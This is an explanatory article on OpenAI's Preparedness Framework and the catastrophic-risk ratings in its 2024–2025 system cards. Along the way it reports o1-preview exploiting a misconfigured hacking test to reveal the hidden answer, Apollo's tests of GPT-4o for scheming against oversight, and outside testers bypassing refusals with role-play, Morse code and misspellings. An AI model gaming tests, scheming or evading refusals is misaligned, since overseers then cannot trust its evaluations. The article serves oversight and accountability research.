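# OpenAI's Preparedness ratings and Safety Advisory Group reviews in its launch documents, 2024 to 2026

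## What the 2023 framework required OpenAI to rate, decide and publish

OpenAI publishes a system card when it launches a major AI model. The card describes the safety tests that staff and outside experts ran, the problems they found and the protections the company put in place. Since 2024, the cards for its leading models have also included ratings of how much each model could help cause a few kinds of severe harm, including biological attacks and large-scale hacking.

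Those ratings follow a written policy, the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI first released on December 18, 2023, in a version marked "Beta". Under it, a team of researchers tests each model, an internal Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviews the results and makes a recommendation, and the company's executives decide what to do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced an April 2025 rewrite of the policy, which replaced its table of ratings with separate reports on capabilities and on safeguards. But the launch documents from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 came out under the 2023 rules and are hard to understand without them.

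### System cards before the framework

System cards are older than the ratings. OpenAI described them to a US government agency in June 2023, in its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023). It had by then published two, for the image generator DALL-E 2 and for GPT-4, and it credited the idea to earlier research on "model cards". It wrote about systems as well as models because a model's effects depend partly on who may use it, for what, and whether anyone is watching for abuse. The framework's ratings also distinguish between a bare model and a protected product.

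A month later OpenAI and several other AI companies made voluntary promises to the US government, listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the sixth, they agreed to publish a report with every significant new model, covering the safety evaluations, the model's important limitations and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The promise applied only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, and companies could withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible.

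A report of this kind doesn't oblige a company to act on its findings. But OpenAI and its partner Microsoft already had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which had to approve the release of any model above a certain level of capability. GPT-4 was the first model it reviewed. OpenAI (2023) explained in an October update for the UK's AI safety summit that the board decided only on releases, not on whether to train a model. The company also said that lessons from the GPT-4 review would inform the new framework.

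### The four categories and the four levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) covers only catastrophic risk, which the company defined as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or the death or severe harm of many people. It does not cover biased answers or erotic content, which take up much of a typical system card. Twelve days before the framework's release, Aleksander Mądry, who led the new Preparedness team, told a US Senate forum that the aim was to replace hypothetical scenarios with measurements. His *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023) also listed the areas his team would measure.

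There were four of them, which the framework calls tracked risk categories:

- Cybersecurity means the use of a model to break into computer systems or disrupt them. Protecting the model itself from theft is a separate matter.
- CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and covers help with creating them.
- Persuasion is the power of a model's output to change what people believe or do. OpenAI put tests of deception and social engineering here.
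- Model autonomy covers a model's ability to act by itself, including copying itself to other computers, acquiring money or computing power, and doing AI research.

In each category a model could score Low, Medium, High or Critical, and each level had its own definition. The CBRN definitions, slightly shortened, give the flavor:

| Level | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Low | Give information about as useful as a textbook or a search engine |
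| Medium | Give existing experts meaningfully better help in creating a known threat |
| High | Enable an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or give anyone with basic training, such as an introductory college biology course, meaningfully better help in creating a CBRN threat |
| Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or give anyone at all meaningfully better help in creating a known one, or, when connected to laboratory equipment, carry out the whole production cycle without a human |

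The levels in the table differ in how much training a would-be attacker needs and how novel the weapon is. OpenAI considered Medium tolerable because a model at that level helps only people who are already experts, and they are few and have reputations to lose. A model rated High could also help people who are not experts.

The other categories follow the same pattern, but their thresholds vary in precision. A model reaches Medium in cybersecurity if it makes skilled attackers more productive by some margin, for example by cutting the time for key tasks by more than half. It reaches High in persuasion if it is as persuasive as "a country-wide change agent", though it is hard to say what experiment would establish that. OpenAI described all the thresholds above Low as speculative and expected to revise them.

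The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, doubted that High and Critical were far enough apart. Under the CBRN definitions, for example, a model that can help anyone who has passed an introductory biology course, and can also teach introductory biology to much of the population, can help nearly anyone with a few months to spare. The gap matters because the two levels carry very different consequences, and a narrow one would leave little time to react.

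OpenAI acknowledged that its list of categories was almost certainly incomplete, so it added a fifth row called "unknown unknowns" to its sample table and promised to keep looking for risks to put there. It didn't define risk levels for this row, so a Low rating there can't mean much more than that nobody had found anything yet.

### Two scores in every category

OpenAI planned to give each model two scores per category and display them in a table called the Scorecard. The pre-mitigation score rated the model without protections. To find it, testers were to look for the worst case they knew how to produce, using prompts tailored to the task and versions of the model trained for a particular kind of misuse. They were to test before, during and after training, and whenever effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had more than doubled.

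The post-mitigation score comes from running the same tests on the model with its protections in place. These could include training the model to refuse certain requests, deleting hazardous material from its training data, or limiting access to trusted users. In OpenAI's sample table, a model as persuasive as a newspaper op-ed scores Medium, and mitigations reduce its persuasiveness to that of a low-quality article, which scores Low. The results in the table are placeholders, with "X%" in place of most figures.

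The accuracy of the second score depends on how hard the testers try to get past the protections. OpenAI said it would look for the worst known case here too. But thezvi argued that no small team can find everything the whole internet will get a model to do after release, and that the thresholds therefore need a margin for what the testers missed. The framework specifies no numerical margin for this.

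A model's overall score is its highest score in any category. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) states this rule directly, while the 2023 framework expresses it through triggers, with the company's obligations starting as soon as the score in one category rises. Averaging the scores would have been a poor alternative, because a model that could help anyone build a biological weapon is no safer if it is bad at hacking.

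### The two gates

OpenAI could deploy a model only if its post-mitigation score was Medium or below, and could develop it further only if that score was High or below. A pre-mitigation score of High in any category required the company to harden its security, so that nobody could steal the model and run it without the protections.

Here is an invented scorecard for an invented model.

| Category | Pre-mitigation | Post-mitigation |
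|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | High | Medium |
| CBRN | Critical | High |
| Persuasion | Medium | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Medium | Low |
| Unknown unknowns | Low | Low |
| **Overall** | **Critical** | **High** |

The overall post-mitigation score is High because of CBRN alone. The company may continue developing the model but may not deploy it. It must also tighten security. Because one of the pre-mitigation scores is Critical, it needs dependable evidence that the model won't start Critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to.

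Suppose OpenAI now decides to offer the model only to vetted laboratories. The framework lists restricting access to trusted parties as a possible mitigation, so the team can score CBRN again on that basis. If the new score is Medium, the overall score falls to Medium and the launch can go ahead, although the model's capabilities and its pre-mitigation score of Critical have not changed. If the earlier protections had failed to bring CBRN below Critical, OpenAI would have had to stop making the model more capable, but it could have continued working to make it safer.

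Both gates depend on the right-hand column. These rules allow OpenAI to sell a model, however dangerous it is without safeguards, once the company is satisfied that the safeguards work. That approach is defensible, but it relies almost entirely on the evidence for the safeguards.

thezvi had a further complaint about the development gate. A company that stops when its model reaches Critical has, by then, built a Critical model, and ought to stop earlier, when more training might plausibly take it there. OpenAI's text goes some way to meet this, because a forecast can set off the same obligations as a measured score. In one of its worked examples, staff discover a much better prompting technique and project that a model still in training will reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months. Training halts until mitigations are in place to hold the score at High. Everything then depends on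 the forecast, and the company admitted that the science behind such forecasts was young.

### From test result to decision

OpenAI's other worked example shows the ordinary route. A newly trained model scores High in persuasion before mitigation.

The Preparedness team's job is to run the tests, keep the Scorecard current and send a monthly report to the SAG, the executives and the board of directors. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that the team had four members on the day the framework came out, with plans for 15 to 20.

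The SAG then judges the evidence, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions, accepts the High rating. This blocks deployment for now and starts the security work. The Preparedness team consults other teams about protections that could lower the score to Medium, the SAG agrees to a plan, and the chair escalates the case with draft next steps and the reasons for them.

OpenAI Leadership, meaning the chief executive or a person they designate, makes the decision, and in the example it approves the plan. The board of directors automatically receives the same documents and may reverse the decision or order a different course. In the example it lets the decision stand. The team continues testing and finds that the protections hold the score at Medium. An outside auditor confirms the result before launch, "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found". In an emergency, the Preparedness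 team can use a fast track to ask the SAG for an urgent review.

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) only advises. Leadership appoints its members and can make decisions without it, and OpenAI stated that the group cannot "filibuster". System cards that say the SAG "recommended" a rating therefore describe its role accurately. thezvi considered this the design's weak point, because decisions to launch and decisions to halt go through the same steps and nobody has a veto, apart from the board's power to reverse a decision. He proposed that a risky launch should require the agreement of the Preparedness team, the SAG, Leadership and the board.

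He did welcome the board's explicit right to overrule, because it gave directors a way to respond to a bad decision without firing the chief executive. The previous board had fired Sam Altman a month earlier, and Altman was back within days. It was unclear whether directors would use the new power. In May 2024 the board set up a Safety and Security Committee with authority to delay a release, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*.

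### What outsiders could expect to see

The Scorecard is the part of this process that readers had the most reason to expect to be public. It is one of the three sections of a public document, and OpenAI wrote that it would show the current risk level in each category and that the Preparedness team would update it often. But the company set no date for a first real scorecard and did not commit to publishing one with each launch.

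The remaining reports and decisions fall under a clause titled "internal visibility", which would open them to the board and to staff, with some redactions. The clause covers the monthly reports, the SAG's recommendations, Leadership's decisions and any reversal by the board. OpenAI also promised independent audits of its evaluations, at intervals the SAG would choose, but did not promise to publish the findings. The web page that accompanied the framework said only that OpenAI planned to "share updates externally", and thezvi remarked that a commitment to publish the reports would have been better.

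System cards appear only once in the framework, in a list of OpenAI's existing safety practices. The promise to publish test results with a new model came from the White House commitments, which predate the Scorecard and the SAG and so mention neither. From the two documents, an outsider in early 2024 could reasonably expect to learn a model's level in each category and something about the tests behind it. OpenAI had not promised to tell the public if the chief executive launched a model against the SAG's advice.

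## GPT-4o and the first published scorecard

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, 2024. Its system card, published on August 8, contained the first scorecard for a real model. GPT-4o can take in text, sound, images and video and reply in text, speech or images, but at launch it replied only in text. Much of the card therefore deals with the voice features that followed, and with faults such as the model occasionally imitating the user's voice. A separate section covers the catastrophic risks.

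For nearly three months before that, outsiders knew little about the ratings. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said that GPT-4o scored no higher than Medium in any of the four categories, but it did not give the level in each. In late July the company added a short notice to the model's web page that gave an overall rating of Medium before and after mitigations, again without a breakdown. The notice was dated May 8, five days before the launch.

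### The ratings

OpenAI wrote in the card that the SAG "recommended classifying" GPT-4o before mitigations as borderline Medium for persuasion and Low for everything else. The persuasion rating made GPT-4o a Medium model overall, so OpenAI was free to launch it.

This scorecard had less detail than the sample in the framework, with one score per category instead of the planned two and no row for unknown unknowns. The missing post-mitigation scores made no practical difference, since GPT-4o was rated only Medium before mitigations. The more important omission was in the CBRN category, where OpenAI rated "Biological Threats" but reported no tests for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, although its launch announcement had listed CBRN as a whole among the things it evaluated.

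### Hacking, biology and autonomy

OpenAI tested GPT-4o's cybersecurity skills on 172 "capture the flag" challenges, hacking competition exercises in which players must find text hidden in a deliberately vulnerable system. They covered web applications, reverse engineering, remote exploitation and cryptography. The model worked in Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, and had up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. With ten attempts at each challenge, it solved 19% of the high-school ones, none of the college ones and 1% of the professional ones. It often started sensibly and corrected mistakes in its code, but then stuck with a strategy that wasn't working or missed the key insight.

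Scores this low make the Low rating easy to accept, even though the test is a poor match for the definition. The framework's Medium threshold depends on how much more productive a skilled attacker becomes with the model's help, and a model that fails alone might still save an expert time. Zach Stein-Perlman (2024), who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, reviewed the card on the forum LessWrong. He thought the set-up sounded good but suspected that better prompting and software around the model might have improved its performance. He also wished that OpenAI had shared some of the tasks, as Google DeepMind had.

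The Low rating in biology is harder to judge. OpenAI and Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous biological agents in national security work, designed questions on five stages of creating a biological threat, from first idea to release. They randomly assigned experts and novices to answer with help from the internet, from GPT-4o, or from a research version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained not to refuse dangerous questions. OpenAI showed the pass rates in a chart but did not discuss them in the text.

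Stein-Perlman read the chart as showing that GPT-4o clearly boosts users on these tasks. He was puzzled that novices scored about as well as experts, and he worried that the study modeled the wrong kind of threat. Because one group in the study had access to the whole internet, a clear boost is hard to reconcile with the framework's definition of Low as information about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. OpenAI said the model didn't help enough to reach Medium, but not how much help would have been enough, so readers cannot check the rating against the chart. The only figure in the text is GPT-4o's score of 69% on an automated test of hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting, based on the model's most common answer out of ten. OpenAI gave no human score for comparison.

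For model autonomy, OpenAI mainly tested whether GPT-4o could take the steps a model would need to copy itself elsewhere and acquire resources. In one task it had to load another language model onto a rented cloud computer and make it available over the internet. In another it had to build a relay for OpenAI's service, which OpenAI described as simple software engineering "in service of fraud". GPT-4o completed some of the steps but failed all 100 full trials. The automatic grader initially passed a few attempts, but staff who read them found failures it had missed, such as a web server that looked right but never drew any text from the language model behind it.

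GPT-4o did better on short problems. It solved 63% of the coding questions from OpenAI's research interviews on the first attempt, and 95% when allowed a hundred attempts at each. OpenAI reported that it fixed 19% of the real software faults in SWE-Bench Verified, and it failed all ten trials on machine learning engineering tasks from the testing organization METR. The contrast supports the Low rating, because the framework's autonomy category concerns long chains of action, where GPT-4o kept losing time to simple mistakes.

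### Why text scored Medium and voice scored Low

OpenAI ran separate persuasion studies for text and for voice. In the text study, participants read articles written by GPT-4o or chatted with it about political topics, and OpenAI compared the change in their opinions with the effect of articles by professional human writers. The AI material was no more persuasive than the human articles overall, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve instances. OpenAI did not explain what an instance was. The chart covers abortion, the minimum wage and immigration, and separates liberals from conservatives, so the twelve may be the combinations of three topics, two political groups and two AI formats (articles and chats).

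The voice study measured hypothetical party preferences. It had more than 3,800 participants, all from US states where the Senate race was not close. Some listened to a recorded clip and others had a conversation, and the speaker was either GPT-4o or a human. OpenAI surveyed them again a week later, then played them clips with opposing arguments to limit any lasting influence.

| Format | AI, at once | Human, at once | AI, a week later | Human, a week later |
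|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 5.74% | 8.85% | 0.82% | 1.78% |
| Audio clip | 6.08% | 7.82% | −0.72% | 1.19% |

The immediate effect size of GPT-4o's conversations was 65% of that of human conversations, and the effect size of its clips was 78% of that of human clips. Most of the effect had disappeared after a week for both GPT-4o and the human speakers.

Voice was rated Low because it wasn't more persuasive than the human comparison in either format, while text "marginally" crossed into Medium. OpenAI set the thresholds before it saw the results, which is good practice, but it didn't publish the thresholds. The different ratings don't show that GPT-4o is more persuasive in writing than in speech, because the two studies covered different opinions and compared the model with different human material.

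Three wins out of twelve is weak evidence for Medium. If the model and the professional writers were equally good, luck would put the model ahead about half the time, and OpenAI did not say whether the three differences were larger than chance would produce. But rating text as Medium had no consequences for the company, and Stein-Perlman said that the Medium thresholds "don't matter at all". OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, and one outside safety researcher told Fortune (2025) that the risk is hard to evaluate before deployment.

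### The outside tests

METR and Apollo Research, two independent organizations that test AI models, also examined GPT-4o, but only after the text version was in public use. METR built a simple software agent on the model and gave it long tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general research. It compared the results with those of people working under different time limits. Of the sample tasks OpenAI published, the easiest was converting data from one structure to another, which takes a human expert 5 to 55 minutes. The longest was training a program to classify monkey sounds, which takes almost 16 hours.

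In the web version of the card, OpenAI counted 77 such tasks and referred readers to METR's own report and a chart for the findings. In a version dated October 2024, OpenAI counted 86 tasks and added that METR had found no significant increase in these abilities over GPT-4.

Apollo tested GPT-4o for the abilities a model would need for scheming, which it defines as gaming oversight to achieve a goal. GPT-4o was strong at reasoning about other people's beliefs in simple written questions and moderate at answering questions about itself as an AI. It was weak when it had to use such reasoning while carrying out a task. In one group of tasks, for example, it had to recognize that it could succeed only by first modifying itself or a future copy of itself. Apollo concluded that GPT-4o was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming. According to OpenAI, Apollo used basic agents and made only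 a modest effort to elicit the model's best performance, so more thorough testing might have produced higher scores.

Both sets of results agree with the Low rating for autonomy. Neither can have informed the decision to launch in May.

### One week of testing

In July 2024, before OpenAI published the card, the Washington Post reported that the company had rushed the tests. Three people familiar with the matter described pressure on safety staff to meet a May launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process." According to the Post, testers compressed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees, and the company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

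A member of the Preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, confirmed that the team had a single week for the tests. He said this was long enough to complete them but that the timing had been "squeezed". He also said that in April he and company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed the tests in advance and had human evaluators ready in several cities. It also warned the SAG to expect limited time to analyze the results.

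OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the launch had been stressful but that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and would allow more time in future. In October, Fortune (2024) reported, citing sources familiar with the situation, that staff had had nine days to test the model. That month OpenAI defended its process as "deliberate and empirical" in a statement to Axios and pointed to the Medium rating (*OpenAI speeds ahead as it shifts to for-profit*, 2024).

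These accounts conflict less than they seem to. All sides in the July article accepted that the testing was short, and the employees who complained had expected GPT-4o to pass. They objected that the company had decided to launch before it had the results. The fallback plan partly answers that objection, because an alarming result would have changed which model the company released, although it would apparently have launched a version of GPT-4o either way. The warning to the SAG is harder to excuse, because the group's job is to judge the evidence.

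### What the scorecard shows about the decision

Stein-Perlman had complained during these months that OpenAI was publishing neither the scorecard nor its evaluations. The complaint seems fair. The framework set no deadline, but OpenAI launched a model, announced that it had evaluated it under the framework, and then held back the promised category ratings for three months. When the card appeared, Stein-Perlman greeted it with "At last" and praised OpenAI for publishing it. He said the outside tests were better than nothing, but that testing before deployment would have been much better.

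The card lets a reader judge whether the ratings were plausible. GPT-4o failed every full autonomy trial and nearly every professional hacking challenge, so it was far from a High rating in those areas, and a few more weeks of testing would probably not have changed that. The biology rating is less well supported because the card states no threshold for it.

It is a much poorer guide to what OpenAI knew on launch day. OpenAI wrote that it had tested the model throughout development, with "a final sweep before model launch". The week in the press reports may have been that final sweep, but the company gave no dates for individual tests. The voice study included a second survey a week after the first and could hardly have fitted into a single week, so at least some of the evidence must come from earlier or later. OpenAI also did not say when the SAG made its recommendation or how long the group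 had the results. The May 8 date on the web notice suggests that an overall rating existed before the launch, but the notice went online more than two months after the launch.

OpenAI disclosed even less about who approved the release. It wrote in the system card that the SAG had "reviewed" the evaluations and mitigations "as part of our safe deployment process", but did not name who made the final decision. In October it told Axios that GPT-4o "was determined safe to deploy", without saying who had made that decision, though the framework assigned it to OpenAI Leadership.

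## The o1, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5 scorecards

OpenAI published five more scorecards after GPT-4o's, all between September 2024 and February 2025. Four were for o1-preview, o1, o3-mini and the model behind deep research. These are reasoning models, a new type that OpenAI trained to work through a problem in a long chain of thought before answering. o3-mini is a smaller, faster model that is particularly good at coding, and deep research searches the web for many minutes and then writes a report. The fifth scorecard was for GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest language model at the time, which it trained in much the same way as GPT-4o.

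OpenAI rated o1-preview, o1, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5 Medium overall, which allowed it to launch them. The ratings by category changed more. o1-preview scored Medium for CBRN and persuasion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as "medium risk" for persuasion and bioweapons*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* notes that o1 had the same ratings in December 2024. OpenAI (2025) described o3-mini as its first model to reach Medium for autonomy. Less than a month later, OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reported the first Medium for cybersecurity.

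| Model | Date of card | CBRN | Cybersecurity | Persuasion | Model autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | Medium (first) | Low | Medium | Low |
| o1 | December 2024 | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| o3-mini | January 31, 2025 | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium (first) |
| Deep research | February 25, 2025 | Medium | Medium (first) | Medium | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | February 27, 2025 | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

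GPT-4.5 went back to Low in two categories because it was weaker in the areas tested. OpenAI (2025) wrote in the system card that the model was "not a frontier model" and did worse than o1, o3-mini and deep research on most of the tests.

### What it took to reach Medium

In cybersecurity OpenAI still relied on capture-the-flag challenges. Given twelve attempts at each challenge, o3-mini solved 21% of both the college-level and the professional ones, and OpenAI rated it Low. Deep research solved 55% of the college-level challenges and 47% of the professional ones without using the web, and OpenAI rated it Medium. OpenAI wrote that these scores met its indicator for Medium but gave no figure for the indicator in the text, so readers can tell only that it lies between the two models' scores.

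With web access, deep research did much better, solving 91% and 70%. But the challenges were public, and the model had often found solutions other people had posted. OpenAI removed those attempts and recalculated the success rate for single attempts, which fell from 29.6% to 17.7% on the professional challenges. That was within the margin of error of the result without web access. The Medium rating therefore reflects the model's own ability. OpenAI also said that real hacking operations are longer and messier than these exercises, and that it did not think the release posed a significant risk to the public.

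The challenges had other weaknesses as tests. In one, o1-preview found that OpenAI had misconfigured the test system. It used the error to start a modified version of the program it was supposed to break into, one that displayed the hidden text. The Decoder reported that OpenAI considered this harmless but also saw elements of power seeking in it.

The autonomy rating seems to have depended on software engineering. Deep research fixed 68% of the real software faults in SWE-bench Verified, against about 48% for o1 and 38% for GPT-4.5, both of which OpenAI rated Low. Part of the gap with o1 may come from the better software tools OpenAI used in its later tests. On MLE-bench, where an AI agent competes in data-science contests, OpenAI reported that o1, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5 all won at least a bronze medal in 11% of contests, so that test can't have separated the Medium models (o3-mini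 and deep research) from the Low ones. OpenAI kept the Medium models below High because both did badly on tests of real machine learning research.

Persuasion stayed at Medium throughout, though the evidence for the rating weakened. For deep research, OpenAI had people compare the model's arguments with human replies from a Reddit forum where users ask others to change their minds. The model's arguments ranked in the top 10 to 20% of the human ones. For GPT-4.5, the card lists only two persuasion tests, both games between AI models, so neither measures whether the model can persuade a person. GPT-4.5 got GPT-4o to hand over money in 57% of conversations, often by asking for just two or three dollars, and tricked it into saying a codeword in 72%. OpenAI wrote in both February cards that it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion risk.

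### How OpenAI reached Medium for o1 in biology

OpenAI rated the o1 models Medium because it concluded that they could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. It concluded that they could not help novices do this, because the work requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models couldn't replace.

The second conclusion kept the rating below High, but OpenAI's evidence for it in September 2024 was weak. OpenAI was developing a laboratory study with Los Alamos National Laboratory but released o1-preview before the study was finished, and cited three multiple-choice tests instead. Luca Righetti examined the tests on the blog Planned Obsolescence and argued that they would support OpenAI's conclusion only if they were clearly easier than coaching a novice and the model clearly failed them.

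The final o1-preview scored 81% on ProtocolQA, a test of finding errors in laboratory instructions, while human experts with internet access scored about 79%. A near-final version scored 69% on a test of tacit knowledge, meaning practical details that rarely appear in print, but OpenAI gave no expert score for that test. The model fell clearly short of experts only on Cloning Scenarios, a set of puzzles about copying and joining DNA, where it scored 39% and they scored 60%. But experts use specialized software for those puzzles and need 10 to 60 minutes for each, so a model could fail them and still be useful to a beginner. Righetti could not tell from these results whether o1-preview was High, and doubted that OpenAI could.

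OpenAI then added harder tests and measured how well experts did on them. Its 2025 cards include o1's scores for comparison, though these may differ slightly from the figures the SAG saw in December.

| Test | o1 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, multiple choice | 59% | 40% (average) |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | Between 63% and 68% | 63% (80th-percentile expert), 80% (expert consensus) |
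| ProtocolQA, answers in the model's own words | About 24% | 42% (median expert), 54% (expert consensus) |
| WMDP biology, a quiz on hazardous knowledge | 86% | None given |

The virology score is for the post-mitigation model, but OpenAI ran some other tests on both the pre-mitigation and post-mitigation versions. In one, 46 biology experts compared the models' answers with those of human experts, judging how accurate, understandable and easy to carry out in a laboratory they were. OpenAI published combined results only for the pre-mitigation models because the post-mitigation ones refused to answer at some stages. Another test had the models do a laboratory assistant's computer work. Both versions of o1 scored 83% at finding a virus's genetic sequence in a public database and 0% at ordering DNA.

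o1 outscored most experts on multiple-choice questions, but when it had to write out how to fix a failed experiment, it scored little more than half what the median expert did. These results fit a Medium rating. The written test answers part of Righetti's objection, because the multiple-choice version of ProtocolQA had made o1-preview look as good as the experts.

But these scores are for a model working alone, while the definition of High concerns a person working with one. Righetti pointed to GPT-4o, which had raised novices' scores on long biology questions from 20–30% to 50–70%, although OpenAI later reported that the model scored around zero by itself. He acknowledged that OpenAI might have changed the questions or the grading in between. If it hadn't, a model's own score could be a poor guide to how much it helps a novice, and OpenAI relied mostly on such scores for o1.

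### Why the post-mitigation rating stayed the same

The post-mitigation rating depended little on the test results. For example, OpenAI rated the post-mitigation version of GPT-4.5 Medium for CBRN, even though it scored 0% on long questions about all five stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. The pre-mitigation version scored between 0% and 59%, depending on the stage.

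OpenAI explained this only in the o3-mini card, where it wrote that the SAG set the two ratings equal "to err on the side of caution". That caution was justified, because a refusal in a test doesn't guarantee one in use. Outside testers working with OpenAI got past some of deep research's refusals with role-playing, Morse code and deliberate misspellings. Refusals also affected only openly dangerous questions. On ordinary laboratory troubleshooting, GPT-4.5 scored 18% with or without its protections, and o3-mini scored 23% with them and 18% without.

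OpenAI also had nothing to gain from a lower score. It could already deploy a Medium model, and to justify a Low it would have had to prove that its safeguards were hard to break. The post-mitigation rating could affect a launch only if a model first reached High, and none did in this period. The framework's most important claim, that good safeguards can make a dangerous model safe to sell, was still untested when OpenAI replaced the scorecard in April 2025. By then the web page for the deep research card showed only one rating per category.

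Testing both versions was still worthwhile. Anyone who tested only the protected GPT-4.5 would have seen scores of zero and might have concluded that the model contained no knowledge of biological weapons. Comparing the versions can also show what the protections achieve. OpenAI asked ten radiological and nuclear experts to probe the unprotected o3-mini. They initially rated 8 of 123 conversations High, but further expert reviews lowered all eight to Medium or Low. When OpenAI gave the same prompts to the protected model, all its answers were rated Low, and most were refusals.

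Even the unprotected models may not have been the worst case, because OpenAI trained them to answer every request, not to be good at designing weapons. A former OpenAI employee wrote in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that only OpenAI had committed to testing versions trained for a specific dangerous task, and that there was limited evidence of it doing so. In the 2025 cards, OpenAI listed custom training among its methods for o3-mini and deep research, but only prompting and the software around the model for GPT-4.5.

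### What the cards say about the SAG

The o3-mini and deep research cards explain how OpenAI uses test scores to set risk ratings. The Preparedness team runs "indicator" tests, whose results suggest a possible risk level. If a model reaches or nears an indicator threshold, the SAG analyzes the data further before deciding on the rating, so a high score alone doesn't determine it.

OpenAI was less consistent about how much authority the group had. It wrote that the SAG "recommended classifying" o3-mini as Medium, but that the group "classified" deep research and GPT-4.5. Elsewhere in the o3-mini card, OpenAI wrote that the SAG "determines a risk level for each category". Under the 2023 framework, the group only advised OpenAI Leadership. The wording may just be loose, or Leadership may have come to leave the ratings to the SAG and decide only on the launch. OpenAI did not say in any of these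 passages who approved the release.

### Which version of o1 did OpenAI test?

When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, some readers noticed that it did worse than o1-preview on several of OpenAI's own tests. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon explained on social media that OpenAI had run the preparedness tests on an earlier version of o1, which was worse at following instructions. Roon added that the released o1 was better than o1-preview "in every meaningful way".

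Zvi found this unacceptable. OpenAI had published the document alongside o1 and labeled the results as o1's, but readers had to learn from an employee's posts that many of them came from a weaker model. He asked the company on December 11 which results applied to the released version, and two days later had received no substantive reply.

roon's explanation, which the LessWrong post *Reminder AI safety is also a behavioral economics problem* quotes, was that progress was so fast that OpenAI had to write more of these cards. He added that "the preparedness evals are more to certify that models aren't dangerous" than to show off what they can do. This was an informal comment and not a company statement. It is also a weak defense, because a company that wants to certify a model as safe has to test a version at least as capable as the one it sells. Results from a weaker version are fine for modest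 advertising but can't rule out a danger in the stronger one.

The difference between versions can be large enough to change how a model compares with human experts. In September, OpenAI had also tested a near-final version of o1-preview, which scored 74.5% on ProtocolQA, below the experts. The final model scored 81%, which put it above them. OpenAI disclosed the difference at the time.

The mistake probably didn't change o1's overall rating. Zvi suspected that the released model deserved Medium in more categories, but he would have been surprised if it was High. Later results support him, since deep research outscored o1 on most of the tests that OpenAI reported for both and was still rated only Medium. Zvi worried more about a future High model being rated Medium because OpenAI again tested an old version half-heartedly.

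OpenAI was clearer about model versions in the 2025 cards. It said that outside testers and participants in two persuasion studies had used a near-final version of o3-mini, and that all other results came from the released model. For GPT-4.5, it reran the automated tests on the model it launched, but METR had access only to an earlier version, and only for seven days.

### Three weeks without a deep research card

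OpenAI launched deep research without a system card at the start of February 2025, two or three days after o3-mini, for subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan. The newsletter *AISN 47 Reasoning Models* pointed out that deep research gave the public its first access to the full o3 model, and that nobody outside OpenAI could tell how the model had done on the safety tests.

In *We're in Deep Research*, Zvi published a statement he had obtained from OpenAI. The company said it had tested the early version of o3 that powered deep research, carried out "governance reviews" and found the model to be Medium risk. It said it would publish a system card when it extended access to Plus subscribers. As Zvi understood it, OpenAI's general policy was to test a model before any release, but the company believed it owed the public a report only once the model reached Plus users, free users or outside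 developers.

OpenAI kept its promise and published the card on February 25, the day it began offering deep research to subscribers paying $20 a month, as the blogger Willison (2025) noted. But the distinction between these subscribers and those on the $200 Pro plan is hard to defend, because anyone could buy a Pro subscription and the price would not deter someone planning an attack. Zvi thought the launch went strongly against the spirit of OpenAI's White House promise to report on significant new models. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, agreed that gradual release has value but objected that this doesn't mean "anything goes" at $200 a month.

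The delay also meant that for three weeks outsiders knew only that deep research was Medium overall, as every model since GPT-4o had been. They did not know it was the first to reach Medium for cybersecurity. OpenAI disclosed in the card that it had used the time before the wider release for more human probing and automated testing of some risks, so Pro subscribers were using the product before OpenAI had finished testing it.

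### The warning about the High threshold

The most important news in the card was about biology. OpenAI wrote that several of its tests showed its models to be "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". Being able to do so would raise their rating to High, which OpenAI expected to happen in the near future. It said it was putting more money and effort into safeguards and harder tests. It also urged others to prepare, for example by improving the physical security of dangerous materials.

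OpenAI did not say which tests it meant, and the results it published are mixed. Deep research scored as much as 72% on the tacit-knowledge questions, better than four out of five experts, and up to 62% on virology troubleshooting, where the average person scored 40%. But it scored only 28% on the open-ended version of ProtocolQA, well below the median expert. Biosecurity experts who tried to design new threats with the unprotected model rated none of their 31 scenarios High. A second group of experts thought the average novice "would not be fully enabled" to create a biological threat, but that does not rule out the model giving novices substantial help.

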